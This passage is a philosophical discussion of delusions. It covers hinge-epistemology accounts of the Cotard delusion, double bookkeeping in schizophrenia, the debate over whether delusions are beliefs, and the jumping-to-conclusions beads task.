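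The experience may also be richer than Campbell supposed. In 1998 V. S. Ramachandran and Sandra Blakeslee proposed that people get the idea that they are dead when they lose every emotional response to the world. *Cotard delusion, emotional experience and depersonalisation*, a review of published cases, found that this cannot be right, because many of the patients felt anxiety, guilt, distress or even euphoria. The review suggests that in at least some cases the idea is a response to depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from their own bodies and thoughts. Someone who feels unreal is closer to the thought "I am dead" than someone who feels nothing. But most people with depersonalisation say only that it is *as if* they were dead or unreal, so the experience still doesn't explain why a few believe that they really are.

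Bongiorno and Parrott, in *Delusions and Empiricism*, offer empiricists two other replies. One is that the experience need not be a good reason for the belief, as long as the patient treats it as a reason. They compare her to people who become more confident that other Fs are not G as they see more Fs that are G. Such people have reasons for what they believe, although bad ones. An empiricist who gives this reply can still say that the patient reasons, but has to give up Maher's claim that she reasons well.

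The other reply is that "I am dead" might be the patient's way of saying "I don't feel like I have a body", which makes sense and may well be true. This translation could be right for some patients, but it does not fit JK. Feeling a heartbeat is compatible with not feeling that one has a body in the ordinary way, so if that was all she meant, she had no need to explain her heartbeat away or to insist that her case was unique.

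Campbell looks for the patient's rationality in what she does with the belief once she has it, since he concludes that it does not lie in the step from experience to belief. In his view, she speaks and reasons within a different framework, in which words such as "dead" no longer work as they do for us.

### Hinge propositions

The idea of a framework comes from *On Certainty*, a collection of notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote shortly before his death in 1951. He was interested in statements such as "The world has existed for quite a long time", "This is a hand" and "My name is L.W." We are certain of them, but we did not arrive at them by investigation and would not know how to begin testing them. Philosophers now call such statements framework propositions, or hinge propositions, after his remark "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Coliva's *In Quest of a Wittgensteinian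 Hinge Epistemology* uses "hinge epistemology" for the family of theories about justification that give these certainties a central role.

*Suspension of judgment, hinge style* uses tree rings to illustrate how a hinge works. A scientist can use the rings in an old tree to work out what the atmosphere was like centuries ago. The rings are evidence of this only if the Earth existed then. She has not checked that it did, and the rings could not prove it to someone who doubted it, because he would also doubt that the rings were centuries old. She relies on the age of the Earth to have any evidence about the distant past.

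Hinges differ from beliefs that merely have overwhelming support. I have good evidence that Paris is in France, but I can imagine finding out that I was wrong. If I seriously doubted that I had hands, looking at them would not resolve the doubt, since I have no more reason to trust my eyes than to believe that I have hands. People mostly show their hinges in how they act. Wittgenstein, for example, remarks that he does not check that he has two feet before getting up from a chair.

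People with different hinges may also mean different things by the same words. Ohlhorst's example is an argument about miracles between a believer, who is certain that there is a God, and an atheist, who is certain that there isn't. The believer thinks miracles happen, while the atheist thinks nothing could count as one, so they talk past each other even though both use the word "miracle".

Campbell proposes that a delusion is a hinge for the person who has it. My belief that I am alive is a hinge for me, since I never investigate it and I interpret everything else in light of it. For JK, "I am dead" would have taken its place. This would explain why she had no doubts and why evidence made no difference, since she used the belief to decide what counted as evidence.

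### Three sentences that cannot all be true

A simple example makes the proposal clearer. These three sentences cannot all be true:

- I am dead.
- The dead do not breathe.
- I breathe.

Any two of them imply that the third is false, so a consistent person has to reject at least one, but logic does not determine which.

| The person rejects | She then believes | Who reasons this way |
|---|---|---|
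| "I am dead" | I breathe and the dead do not, so I am alive. | Nearly everyone |
| "I breathe" | I am dead and the dead do not breathe, so what I am doing only resembles breathing. | Some Cotard patients, about other parts of the body |
| "The dead do not breathe" | I am dead and I breathe, so at least one dead person breathes. | JK, about her heartbeat |

Patients have taken both of the unusual routes. One said that he used to have a heart but that something else now beat in its place. He kept the rule that the dead have no working hearts and changed his description of his own body. JK accepted that her heart was beating and changed the rule. Both reasoned validly, as does a person who concludes from her breathing that she is alive, but they refused to give up the belief that they were dead.

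Bayes' theorem gives the same result. Suppose two women each think it 99 per cent likely that the dead never breathe, and then notice that they themselves are breathing. One had thought there was a one in a million chance that she was dead. Her breathing makes that chance even smaller and hardly changes her opinion about the dead. The other was certain that she was dead, which means giving it a probability of 1. No evidence can lower a probability of 1, so her breathing instead lowers the probability that the dead never breathe from 99 per cent to zero. Both women follow the theorem correctly. The comparison isn't perfect, because Wittgenstein thought that we take hinges for granted when we weigh evidence, rather than treating them as hypotheses with a probability of 1.

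JK was therefore procedurally rational, at least on this subject. She noticed a conflict among her beliefs and removed it with only a small change. She made an exception for herself and continued to believe that other dead people feel nothing.

But LT also made her beliefs consistent, and that did not make her delusion more reasonable. The framework account does not justify JK's starting belief that she is dead. Campbell attributes that belief to an "organic malfunction" of the brain, which would explain why she has it but gives her no reason to hold it. In the terms used earlier, acquiring the delusion is arational, but reasoning from it may be rational.

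It is harder to say whether keeping the delusion is rational. If "I am dead" is a hinge, JK did not misjudge the evidence of her heartbeat, because she never treated the question as open. But nobody has evidence for ordinary hinges either, so the account needs some other way to show that "I am alive" is a better hinge than "I am dead". Ohlhorst proposes that delusions are dysfunctional hinges, which pervert the function of certainty much as an autoimmune disease perverts the function of the immune system. This seems right for JK, because ordinary certainties enable people to find things out, while hers prevented her from learning anything about her condition from her heartbeat.

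### Whether the belief comes before the experience

In 2004, the philosophers Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie pointed out that Campbell makes two independent claims. The first is that brain damage produces the belief directly, and that the belief then changes the patient's experience. A woman who is certain that she is dead would find that everything had lost its meaning, and a man who is certain that his wife is an impostor would stop feeling warmth towards her. The second is that the belief functions as a hinge, which it could do whatever had caused it.

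The causal claim in Campbell's theory faces serious problems. Bayne and Pacherie ask why, if brain damage can directly install a belief, people do not have delusions about as many subjects as they have beliefs. They also ask how a disturbed belief could suppress the skin responses of Capgras patients. This second question is harder to answer because DS lacked the response to celebrities, whom he never took for impostors. Ohlhorst replies to the first that people with delusional disorder have delusions about almost any subject, but he concedes that the causal claim is the weak point of the theory. He expects that some delusions start with a belief, others with an experience, and most with a mixture of the two.

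Bayne and Pacherie add that Campbell makes the patient less rational than Maher did, because Maher's patient can point to her experience as a reason for her belief, while the belief of Campbell's patient simply appeared. Ohlhorst answers that Campbell wanted to make sense of the patient's state, not of how she got there. He adds that healthy people also sometimes find that they have picked up a belief for no apparent reason. That is true, but they usually drop the belief once somebody gives them good evidence against it.

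### Is the delusion really a hinge?

Bayne and Pacherie also have three objections to the claim that delusions function as hinges. They accept that patients protect delusions from evidence as firmly as other people protect their basic certainties, but they doubt that delusions have the other features we would expect of a hinge.

Patients often recognise that their delusions are bizarre. They would not believe a similar story from somebody else, and some admit that their own is hard to believe. A hinge, however, should seem completely normal to the person who has it. Ohlhorst replies that the hinge concerns only the patient. JK was certain that *she* was dead in spite of her heartbeat, but this certainty did not include the idea that dead people in general have heartbeats. Wittgenstein allowed for personal hinges of this kind, such as his certainty about his own name.

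This explains how JK could reject for others what she accepted for herself, but not why her own case seemed strange to her. The blog post *hinges, again* (2018) defends the comparison between delusions and hinges but notes that people hardly ever state their hinges outside philosophy classes, whereas patients do state their delusions. JK also recognised that other people might find her claim difficult to grasp, which suggests that she had kept the ordinary certainties about life and death and held the delusion alongside them.

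The second objection is that delusions are often isolated. If "I am dead" were the basis of a patient's thinking, it should affect nearly everything she thinks and does. But many patients draw few conclusions from their delusions and go on living much as before. Ohlhorst again replies that the hinge is narrow. A man who is certain that God has chosen him need not conclude that God has, or hasn't, chosen other people.

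This reply fails for the Cotard delusion, because a certainty about only one person can still have enormous consequences for that person. If I am dead, I have no need to eat, nobody can kill me and there is no point in seeing a dentist. Cotard's own patient did conclude that she had no need to eat, and her delusion looks very much like a hinge. A patient who says that she is dead and then asks what is for lunch has an equally narrow belief, but it affects her reasoning and behaviour much less. Ohlhorst accepts that, on his theory, a belief that does not function as a hinge is not a full-blown delusion. This keeps the theory consistent by excluding many people whom psychiatrists would diagnose as deluded.

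The remaining objection is about meaning. Campbell holds that a change of hinges changes what the patient's words mean. He compares this to a scientific revolution, after which scientists on opposite sides can't fully understand each other. But we seem to understand a Capgras patient easily. Bayne and Pacherie ask what he could believe, if not that an impostor has replaced his wife. Ohlhorst largely agrees. He thinks a patient's words keep most of their usual meaning, and only a few of the conclusions she draws from them change. For JK, "I am dead" no longer implies "I feel nothing", but "he is dead" still implies "he feels nothing".

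This position is sensible, but it gives up much of Campbell's argument. Campbell introduced the change of meaning to show that the patient was rational despite appearances. If "dead" keeps nearly its ordinary meaning, JK believes something plainly false, and we no longer need a special framework to interpret her. A complete change of meaning would not help Campbell either. JK's reasoning is impressive only if "dead" kept enough of its ordinary meaning for her three sentences to conflict. If she had used it for a condition in which people breathe and have heartbeats, she would have had nothing to revise.

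### Thornton's objection

Tim Thornton argues that the idea of an abnormal hinge makes no sense, so it cannot help us understand anybody. His argument relies on the connection between hinges and meaning. In normal circumstances, "This is a hand" shows what we mean by "hand" rather than reporting a discovery, and if someone doubted it in good light, we would wonder whether he knew the word. Thornton concludes that hinges work rather like rules of grammar.

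Thornton borrows Wittgenstein's example of the phrase "Milk me sugar", which has no meaning in English. We could decide that it means "Bring me sugar", but then it would no longer be strange. If we leave all the words with their present meanings, there is nothing to understand. Thornton thinks that we face the same choice with abnormal hinges. We can reinterpret "I am dead" until it makes sense, but then it loses the strangeness that the theory was supposed to explain. Or we can leave it as it is and admit that we do not know what it would be to take it for granted.

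The patient might instead have a complete worldview entirely different from ours. Thornton rejects this possibility by appealing to Davidson and the philosopher John McDowell, who argued against the idea of wholly alien ways of understanding the world. Ohlhorst rejects it more simply, because we can always communicate with patients to some extent. The remaining possibility is a local change in an otherwise normal framework. Thornton objects that rules of grammar exist only where people share them, and a delusion is by definition not shared by the community.

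Ohlhorst replies that we often reason from assumptions that conflict with our own certainties. Mathematicians work out what follows in curved space, even though our everyday certainties assume that space is flat, and psychiatrists could likewise work out what follows from "I am dead". He also compares an unshared hinge to a game of chess that somebody plays alone in his head. Other people cannot take part, but the player is still following the rules. An unshared hinge is similarly damaged, because it no longer helps people to exchange knowledge, but it can still organise one person's thinking.

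The chess example shows that a rule can guide someone who is alone. But the player learned chess from other people, and we call his game chess because they could check his moves if he described them. JK also learned the word "dead" from other people, and she still used it normally about everybody but herself. An unshared certainty therefore seems possible as long as much shared language surrounds it. *Belief beyond reason*, a recent work on general hinge epistemology, goes further and treats hinges as relative to each individual's perspective. If that is correct, Thornton cannot rule out a private hinge merely because it is private.

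The geometry example is less convincing. A mathematician who changes one axiom has exact rules for working out the consequences, but we have no such rules for JK. From "I am dead" and "I feel my heart beat" we could not have predicted whether she would deny the heartbeat or treat herself as an exception, and other patients do deny such things. Eilan, who supports the framework account, admits that although we can "fall in, to an extent" with a deluded person's reasoning, we cannot keep it up, because we can treat the delusion only as a limited hypothesis and cannot adjust all our other certainties to fit it. Ohlhorst's replies therefore show that an abnormal hinge is possible, but not that it makes the patient as understandable as Campbell hoped.

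Thornton also doubts that people believe their hinges. We normally just stand up, without believing that we have two feet in the way we believe that it will rain. Hinge theorists disagree about this: Crispin Wright treats hinges as beliefs of a kind, while Duncan Pritchard and Danièle Moyal-Sharrock do not. Ohlhorst expects the answer for hinges to hold for delusions too, since neither responds to reasons. If so, a defender of Campbell may have to accept that JK's delusion was not a belief, which is awkward for a theory meant to show that she had intelligible beliefs.

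### Certainties that harden, and certainties that fail

Later writers have kept the idea that delusions involve hinges but have given different accounts of what happens to those hinges. Eilan, who gives emotion a larger role, suggests that a strange belief becomes a hinge when a strong feeling makes it seem significant. Jealousy, for example, can turn a man's testable suspicion about his wife into a certainty that affects how he interprets everything she does. This account would fit the anxiety and guilt that many Cotard patients report, and it would make their delusion partly understandable, as Jaspers allowed secondary delusions to be. It also makes the patient less reasonable than Campbell's account does, since a strong feeling is not a reason to stop testing a belief.

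Robert Klee proposed in 2004 that only "stark" delusions, such as the belief that one is dead, involve abnormal hinges. "Pedestrian" delusions, such as a man's conviction that the state is treating him unjustly, concern things that could happen in the world as everyone knows it. Klee attributes them to a lack of communication between different parts of the person's beliefs. Hohwy objected that this distinction divides familiar types of delusion. A paranoid man may think that an intelligence agency is listening to his telephone calls or that the Spanish Inquisition is monitoring his thoughts. The second belief is stranger, but it would be odd if the two had completely different explanations. Bardina's *Abnormal Certainty* (2018) uses hinges to explain both stark and pedestrian delusions, and attributes their differences to different kinds of hinge, from certainties about one's own life to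 certainties that everybody shares.

In *Understanding Schizophrenia Through Wittgenstein*, Lalumera contrasts Campbell's theory with that of John Rhodes and Richard Gipps. Campbell thinks that the patient has different framework propositions, whereas Rhodes and Gipps think that the ordinary background of certainties has failed. Most of us never have to consider whether we are making the sun set, because our certainties about ourselves and the world exclude it. Someone who has lost those certainties can say "I am setting the sun", to use one of Rhodes and Gipps's examples. On their account, a patient can take the thought of being dead seriously because she has lost the certainty of being alive, not because "I am dead" has replaced "I am alive" as a hinge.

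Campbell's patient reasons well from a fixed starting point, whereas a patient who has lost her hinges has nothing firm to reason from. She would lack the background that makes something evidence, so her mistakes would not be failures to use evidence properly. Thornton favours an account like this because it explains why we cannot understand some delusions and does not make them seem understandable.

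The philosopher Sofia Jeppsson, who has had psychotic episodes, supports Rhodes and Gipps from experience. In a 2021 paper she describes her delusional episodes as the loss of the bedrock on which her other beliefs rested. She compares this to philosophical scepticism, in which one suspends certainties such as the existence of an external world or of other minds. A sceptic normally does this as an exercise and can stop, but Jeppsson says psychosis feels like being unable to stop. Her account shows that a person can make at least some psychotic experience intelligible to others, which counts against Jaspers. However, it is one person's description and does not concern the belief that one is dead, so we cannot infer from it whether JK had lost her certainties in the same way.

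Bortolotti objected in 2011 that if patients have lost the certainties that hold beliefs in place, their delusions should change constantly, but most delusions change remarkably little. JK, for example, was sure that she was dead and defended that belief rather than moving from one delusion to another.

The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs has a theory of schizophrenic delusions that would answer Bortolotti. He holds that they develop in two stages. First, ordinary certainties stop working and the person's perceptions lose their usual order, which is the condition Jeppsson describes. The delusion appears in the second stage, when the person settles on a new certainty that gives her experience an order again. It then stays fixed because it has ended an intolerable state in which nothing was certain.

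Fuchs's theory, extended to the Cotard delusion, fits well with the evidence about depersonalisation. A woman who no longer feels real has lost something she had always taken for granted, and "I am dead" gives her an explanation she can rely on. It is not unreasonable for her to want one, because nobody can inquire into anything without taking something for granted. But "I am ill" would also have explained why she felt unreal, and it would have let her trust her heartbeat, her doctors and almost everything else she knew. The theory explains why she needed a new certainty, but not why she chose one that required her to reject so much evidence.

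## Delusions that people state but do not act on

JK saw that her heartbeat was hard to reconcile with being dead, and she found an explanation. Other patients contradict themselves without explaining how both claims could be true. *Towards an Understanding of Delusions of Misidentification* (Breen, Caine and colleagues, 2000) describes a woman who said in the same interview that her dead husband was a patient on her ward and that he had been cremated.

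Nobody who knows what cremation is could accept both statements while thinking about them together. Perhaps she believed both but never considered them together. Perhaps she believed only one, and the other expressed something other than a belief. Or perhaps "believes" is too simple a word for her attitude to either.

### Double bookkeeping

Psychiatrists have long noticed a similar gap between what patients say and what they do. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who introduced the concept of schizophrenia, called this gap double bookkeeping in 1911. He observed that patients who claimed to be emperors or popes mostly did ordinary work, and that none of those who claimed to be generals had ever tried to act like one.

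*Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum* (Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen, 2020) describes a man on an open ward who claimed that CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him. He then went out to a kiosk to buy an ice cream, apparently untroubled.

Parnas and his co-authors think such patients live in two realities at once, the ordinary one that everybody shares and a private one with its own rules about space, time and contradiction. They draw on the psychologist Louis Sass, who argued that a delusion in schizophrenia belongs to a "subjectivized" reality with no connection to the shared one. On this view, the man with the ice cream had not miscalculated his chances of survival, because the agents and the kiosk belonged to different realities.

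Two people who thought their tap water was toxic responded differently. A woman with delusional disorder, a condition in which a person has delusions but few other signs of psychosis, complained to her doctor and to the authorities. When inspectors found nothing wrong, she decided that the doctor, the engineers and the mayor were conspiring. A patient with schizophrenia contacted nobody, and stored the water in special containers in "fresh air" before drinking it. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* draws the same contrast, noting that people with schizophrenia often don't look for proof of their delusions or try to convince others. The second patient did act on the delusion, but didn't try to deal with the danger in a way that other people would recognise as sensible.

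The same research group later interviewed 25 patients in Copenhagen about this, for one to four hours each (Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas, 2023, *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder*). All had schizophrenia except one, who had schizotypal disorder, a related condition. Twenty-four of the 25 described living in two realities. Eighteen of them thought the second reality gave them access to a truer layer of the world, while the other six described being shut inside a private world in their own heads. One patient said the two were easy to keep apart, because in the shared world a table is a table, and in the other there are visions and voices.

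Most patients felt best when they could keep their psychotic reality separate from ordinary reality, and in those periods they usually did not act on their psychotic experiences. In acute episodes the two realities collided. Delusions sometimes persisted after recovery. One woman could see that it made no sense for her frontal lobes to consist of starlight, but still felt deep down that they did.

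The figure of 24 out of 25 is weak evidence of how common double bookkeeping is, because the researchers had already proposed the theory, designed the interviews to ask about double reality, and had no comparison group. They also excluded acutely ill people, who are the most likely to act on their delusions. But the interviews are evidence against the idea that these patients are insincere or have failed to notice the ordinary world.

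It is less clear that the second reality is completely separate from the first. It makes some sense to say that ordinary evidence has no bearing on delusions about cosmic forces, but the CIA and the hospital are both part of the shared world. If the man meant that armed men were standing outside the hospital, the quiet street was evidence against his claim, whichever reality he thought he was describing.

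### A man who shot at his second head

In 1984, the psychiatrist David Ames reported a patient who acted on his delusion without hesitation. According to The Neurocritic's *Shooting the Phantom Head (perceptual delusional bicephaly)* (2015), the patient was a 39-year-old Australian man who believed that his wife's gynaecologist's head was on his shoulder, next to his own. His wife had died two years earlier in a car accident while he was driving, and he had suspected her of having an affair with the gynaecologist.

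He could see the second head when he went to bed, and he heard it speak. The voices of Jesus and Abraham told him that he did have two heads. He said the second head kept trying to dominate his normal one, so he decided to shoot it off. He fired six shots, the first at the second head, which he then judged to be "hanging by a thread". At least one shot went through the roof of his mouth. He survived with a bullet wound to the left frontal lobe.

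Some retellings, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, say that he first attacked the head with an axe. The passages of Ames's report that The Neurocritic quotes say only that he had considered it.

Given what he believed, his behaviour made sense. He identified a threat, chose between two weapons and checked the result of his first shot. After surgery and antipsychotic medication, he said that the second head was dead and that he had no worries. This was still consistent with the delusion, because it implied that the head had existed. His belief was extremely irrational, but he did very well by Bortolotti's standard of agential rationality.

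A theory of delusion has to explain how both men behaved. If delusions are beliefs, it is odd that one man walked past his supposed assassins to buy ice cream, but denying that they are beliefs means finding another explanation for why the other man shot himself in the head.

### The argument that delusions are not beliefs

Philosophers who deny that delusions are beliefs usually start from what beliefs normally do. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, lay out the arguments from evidence and action premise by premise. With a third argument about how beliefs fit together, the reasoning runs:

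1. Beliefs fit in with a person's other beliefs, respond to evidence and guide action.
2. Delusions do not.
3. Therefore delusions are not beliefs.

The second premise has plenty of support, and *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?* (Porcher, 2015) collects examples. Most people with the Capgras delusion do not search for the missing spouse or report a kidnapping, and many seem unmoved by what may have happened to the spouse. Bleuler remarked that patients who say they are dogs rarely bark. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft argue that if people do not have to reconcile a state with their beliefs, that state is not a belief.

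But the premise is not true of all delusions. The man who said he had two heads acted on his delusion, and some people with the Cotard delusion stop eating. Patients often argue for their delusions when challenged, and their confidence can rise or fall with experience and reflection. The argument can therefore show at most that some delusions are not beliefs, and anyone who defends it would have to accept that two patients with the same diagnosis might be in quite different states of mind.

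Bortolotti has also suggested, with the psychiatrist Matthew Broome, that a patient may fail to act because he lacks motivation. Schizophrenia often reduces motivation, so a person could believe something, and even intend to act on it, but never do so. This is a plausible explanation of a man who never looks for his missing wife, but it does not explain the man who bought the ice cream. He was motivated enough to leave the building, and someone who thought assassins were waiting outside would only have had to stay inside.

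### What else a delusion could be

Currie proposes instead that a delusion starts as something the person imagines. People can normally tell when they are imagining something. But if a woman imagines that her husband is an impostor and no longer realizes that she is only imagining it, she will think she believes it and will say so sincerely. This explains the contradictions, because people don't have to make what they imagine fit what they know, and they don't usually act on it, for example by calling the police.

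On Currie's account, the imagining itself isn't irrational. The patient's mistake is to think she believes something that she only imagines. But this mistake looks very much like a delusion, because she is sure that she believes it, and neither her own behaviour nor her doctors' questions change her mind. If the mistake is itself a belief, then Currie has accepted that a belief can resist evidence in the same way that was supposed to show delusions aren't beliefs. Parnas and colleagues also reject the comparison with imagination, because their patients found the second reality truer and more profound than the ordinary one. But patients could be wrong about that, and on Currie's theory they would be.

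In 2009, Andy Egan suggested a compromise in which delusions play part of the role of belief and part of the role of imagination. A person might assert the delusion and feel certain of it, as with a belief, but draw few conclusions from it and seldom act on it, as with something imagined. Because the mixture can vary, Egan can accommodate both the man who bought the ice cream and the man who fired the gun. But his proposal makes it harder to say what rationality requires. A belief should change when the evidence does, while what we imagine need not, so it is not obvious how a state that is partly both should respond to evidence.

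German Berrios made a much more radical proposal, that delusions are empty speech acts. He argued that patients who say "I am dead" cannot coherently discuss what they mean, so the words express nothing about themselves or the world. But JK did discuss what followed from being dead, and her answers fitted together. The man with two heads acted on his delusion, and we can explain why he aimed beside his own head only if "I have a second head" meant something to him. Berrios's proposal seems more plausible for some other patients, such as one who said that he was in Boston and in Paris at the same time, and another who said that his mother turned into a different person whenever she put on her glasses.

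Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that there has to be a yes or no answer to whether people believe the delusions they state but do not act on. He thinks that believing something means matching a pattern of dispositions well enough. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of a skater who believes that the ice is thin. She will say that it is thin and agree with others who say so, but she will also skate warily, shudder, picture herself falling through and warn people. Somebody believes that the ice is thin if they have most of these dispositions, but not if they have none.

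Many cases in between fit neither description, and Porcher describes several of Schwitzgebel's. Someone who is gradually forgetting an old colleague's surname may now remember only the first letter, and there need not be any moment at which the belief disappears. A churchgoer believes in God wholeheartedly on Sundays, but during the week he half agrees with friends who mock religion. He may be quite confident of one thing in church and of nearly the opposite in the pub, which is different from being unsure, with 50 per cent confidence all week.

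The man with the ice cream is disposed to say that the agents are there, but not to hide, tremble or warn the nurses. Schwitzgebel would say that he neither quite believes it nor quite fails to. This describes the man accurately, but doesn't explain why he is disposed to say it and not to act on it. On this view he can still be criticised, because even if he has no definite belief about the agents, his words and actions are badly inconsistent. He would fail the procedural and agential standards of rationality, although we could not call any one of his beliefs about the agents unreasonable.

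### Ordinary beliefs fail the same tests

Bortolotti disputes the first premise of the argument, that beliefs must fit together, respond to evidence and guide action. People hold on to prejudices when they meet counterexamples, and scientists go on defending theories that the data have undermined. Hypocrites sincerely recommend what they don't practise. We call all of these beliefs, and if they are, the same faults alone cannot stop a delusion from being one. In her view, everybody's beliefs fall on a continuum of rationality, with delusions towards the very irrational end.

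According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who think delusions are continuous with ordinary beliefs also rely on surveys in which people with no psychiatric diagnosis report ideas much like delusions. These surveys show that strange content is common, but not that healthy people hold such ideas with the same certainty or keep them as separate from everyday life as the Copenhagen patients did.

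Parnas and colleagues think this separation differs in kind from ordinary inconsistency. Someone who campaigns to redistribute wealth may also favour unrestricted capitalism. These views conflict, but he holds both about the same world and could in principle notice the conflict and argue about it. Their patients do not feel that they have a conflict to resolve. If that is right, describing a patient as merely more inconsistent than the campaigner misses what is unusual about him. But a religious believer who is devout on Sundays and indifferent on Mondays seems to live comfortably with a similar division, so something in ordinary life may resemble double bookkeeping.

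The larger worry is that Bortolotti's reply makes the word "belief" too broad to be useful. We credit people with beliefs partly to predict what they will do. If someone can believe that assassins are outside and still walk out to meet them, knowing what he believes doesn't help us predict his behaviour. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe two ways to respond. Revisionists, among whom they include Currie, Egan and Schwitzgebel, would reserve "belief" for states that respond to evidence and guide action, and find another name for the rest. Conservatives would keep using the word as broadly as we do now, except for states that neither affect behaviour nor respond to evidence at all.

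The conservatives have the stronger argument about most delusions. A revisionist who applied the rule consistently would have to say that bigots don't believe their bigoted views and that superstitious people don't believe in bad luck. But the conservative position has a limit, and the man with the ice cream comes close to it, because his delusion seems to have affected little except what he said.

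In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (2017), David Rose, Edouard Machery, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 people in 22 countries whether somebody who sincerely asserts something but does not act accordingly believes it. People generally said that he does. The researchers concluded that people judge what somebody believes first by what he sincerely says and, once they know this, disregard the rest of his behaviour.

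This supports the conservatives' claim that calling delusions beliefs is normal usage, and the agreement across so many countries makes it unlikely that the usage is peculiar to English. A revisionist can accept all of this and still reply that common usage need not be scientifically accurate, since people in many countries also say that the sun rises. Psychologists may need a stricter concept of belief than the everyday one.

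### How irrational can a believer be?

If delusions are beliefs and are extremely irrational, they seem to refute the rationality constraint. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, put the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Delusions are beliefs.
- If delusions are beliefs, they fall below even minimal standards of rationality.
- All beliefs are at least minimally rational.

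Currie and Ravenscroft reject the claim that delusions are beliefs, and Maher would reject the claim that they are so irrational. Bortolotti instead gives up Davidson's constraint that a person must have a broadly sensible outlook to have beliefs. She argued in her 2005 paper on the background of rationality that we can explain what some deluded people do by citing their beliefs and wishes, even though they lack such an outlook. For example, the man's belief that he had two heads explains the shooting, even if an interpreter doesn't find that belief reasonable.

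Smithies and colleagues think Bortolotti's conclusion is right but that delusions don't support it. She says delusions are beliefs because they are connected in some way with evidence, other beliefs and behaviour. But if a man's belief that the soup was poisoned only made him whistle, we would not count the whistling as a sign of the belief. The connections have to make at least a little sense, and that requirement is already a minimal rationality constraint. So by Bortolotti's own criteria, delusions that qualify as beliefs are rational enough to satisfy that constraint.

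That objection seems correct. Bortolotti's case against Davidson's more demanding background of rationality still stands, but delusions are no longer counterexamples to a very low minimum standard of rationality.

Smithies and his co-authors reject even a low minimum, for a different reason. They borrow a character from the philosopher David Lewis, a "madman" who feels pain just as we do but whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects. Their argument applies the same idea to belief in stages:

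1. Real people with the Capgras delusion differ in how far they act and reason on it, but all of them feel convinced that it is true. It is this conviction that makes us call every case a belief.
2. We can imagine "super-Capgras", in which a man feels the same conviction but it has no sensible connection with his evidence, his reasoning, his actions or even his speech. He still believes that his wife is an impostor.
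3. We can imagine someone all of whose beliefs are like this, and then a whole community of such people.
4. So having beliefs does not require any rationality at all.

They add that irrationality comes in degrees, with no principled place to draw a line. Drawing it just below the most irrational human would be arbitrary.

The first stage is persuasive. We give sincere assertion special weight, as the study by Rose and colleagues suggests, and we take it to express what a person feels sure of. But the second stage removes the assertion, which was our evidence for the belief, and keeps only the feeling. It is then hard to say what the man feels convinced of. If the feeling never leads him to say "impostor", to look at his wife differently or to infer anything about her, we need some reason to think that it is about her rather than something else. Smithies and colleagues reply that being convinced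 of one thing feels different from being convinced of another, and that this difference may help to determine what the feeling is about. Anyone who accepts that will probably accept the rest of the argument. Davidson and Dennett would not, since they thought that belief depends on how an interpreter could make sense of someone's behaviour.

The complaint about arbitrary lines is weaker. There is no exact moment at which we forget a colleague's name, but we do forget it.

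In *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, Ganapini defends a minimum standard for belief that most deluded people can meet. When people notice that a belief conflicts with something else they think, they must react in a way aimed at removing the conflict, but the belief need not respond to evidence. They may give up the belief, but they may also feel distressed, avoid the troublesome evidence or invent an explanation. These other reactions are poor ways to find out the truth, but they show that the contradiction bothers the person, which Ganapini thinks distinguishes believing from imagining. A film director, for example, can work on two incompatible stories in one day without feeling any need to reconcile them.

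Ganapini gives the example of a woman who thought an impostor had replaced her son. When someone pointed out how alike the two looked, she said that the impostor's eyes were a different colour and that her real son would not kiss her. Ganapini also quotes a patient who had believed she was dead and who learned to avoid evidence that she was alive, because it "pointed to my insanity". Both women pass this test for belief, however bad their reasoning was, and JK would pass it easily.

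Currie's opponents need a reason to deny that all delusions are imaginings, and the test also provides one. It is harder to apply to double bookkeeping. Some of the Copenhagen patients knew that their two realities conflicted and were quite calm about it, which Ganapini considers a mark of imagination. But she also lists splitting the mind into compartments among the ways believers cope with contradictions. If a patient keeps his delusion in a compartment, we therefore cannot tell from his calm whether he is a believer who has dealt with a conflict or an imaginer who never had one.

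For other patients the test has a clear result. Parnas and colleagues describe a woman who sometimes heard her mother talking about her when her mother was not there. When she asked her mother about it in the evening, her mother denied it, and the woman was distressed because she did not know which to believe. She treated what she had heard and what her mother told her as competing claims about the same event, which is how people treat beliefs. For the woman who spoke of her husband's cremation, we would want to know how she would respond if the interviewer repeated her two statements to her. If she tried to reconcile them, Ganapini would count them as beliefs.

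### The beads task

All of these arguments rely on the assumption that something is wrong with how deluded people handle evidence. Psychologists have tried to measure this problem, most often with the beads task.

In a common version, the experimenter shows the participant two jars of coloured beads. One has 85 orange beads and 15 black ones, and the other has the proportions reversed. The experimenter hides the jars, chooses one and draws beads from it one at a time. The participant can ask for as many beads as she likes before saying which jar they came from. Researchers usually say that someone who decides after one or two beads has "jumped to conclusions".

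The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several studies, starting in the late 1980s, in which people with delusions needed less evidence than others to reach a conclusion. It is uncertain whether this haste is related to their delusions. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *Everything in Its Right Place* said that large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found it to be common in schizophrenia but not specifically associated with delusions, and that the idea had "lost its explanatory force". However, Robert Dudley and colleagues concluded in a 2016 meta-analysis that among people with psychosis, those who jump to conclusions are somewhat more likely to have delusions. Even if they are right, haste may not cause delusions, since both might result from the same illness.

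It is also questionable whether deciding early is a mistake. If the jars are equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives the following probabilities when every bead so far has been orange:

| Orange beads drawn | Probability that it is the mostly orange jar |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.99 |

Someone who answers after two orange beads will be right 97 times in 100. Unless a wrong answer would have serious consequences, that seems a good time to stop, and someone who asks for ten beads is more careful than the problem requires. The task shows that some groups stop earlier than others, but not that those groups are less rational.

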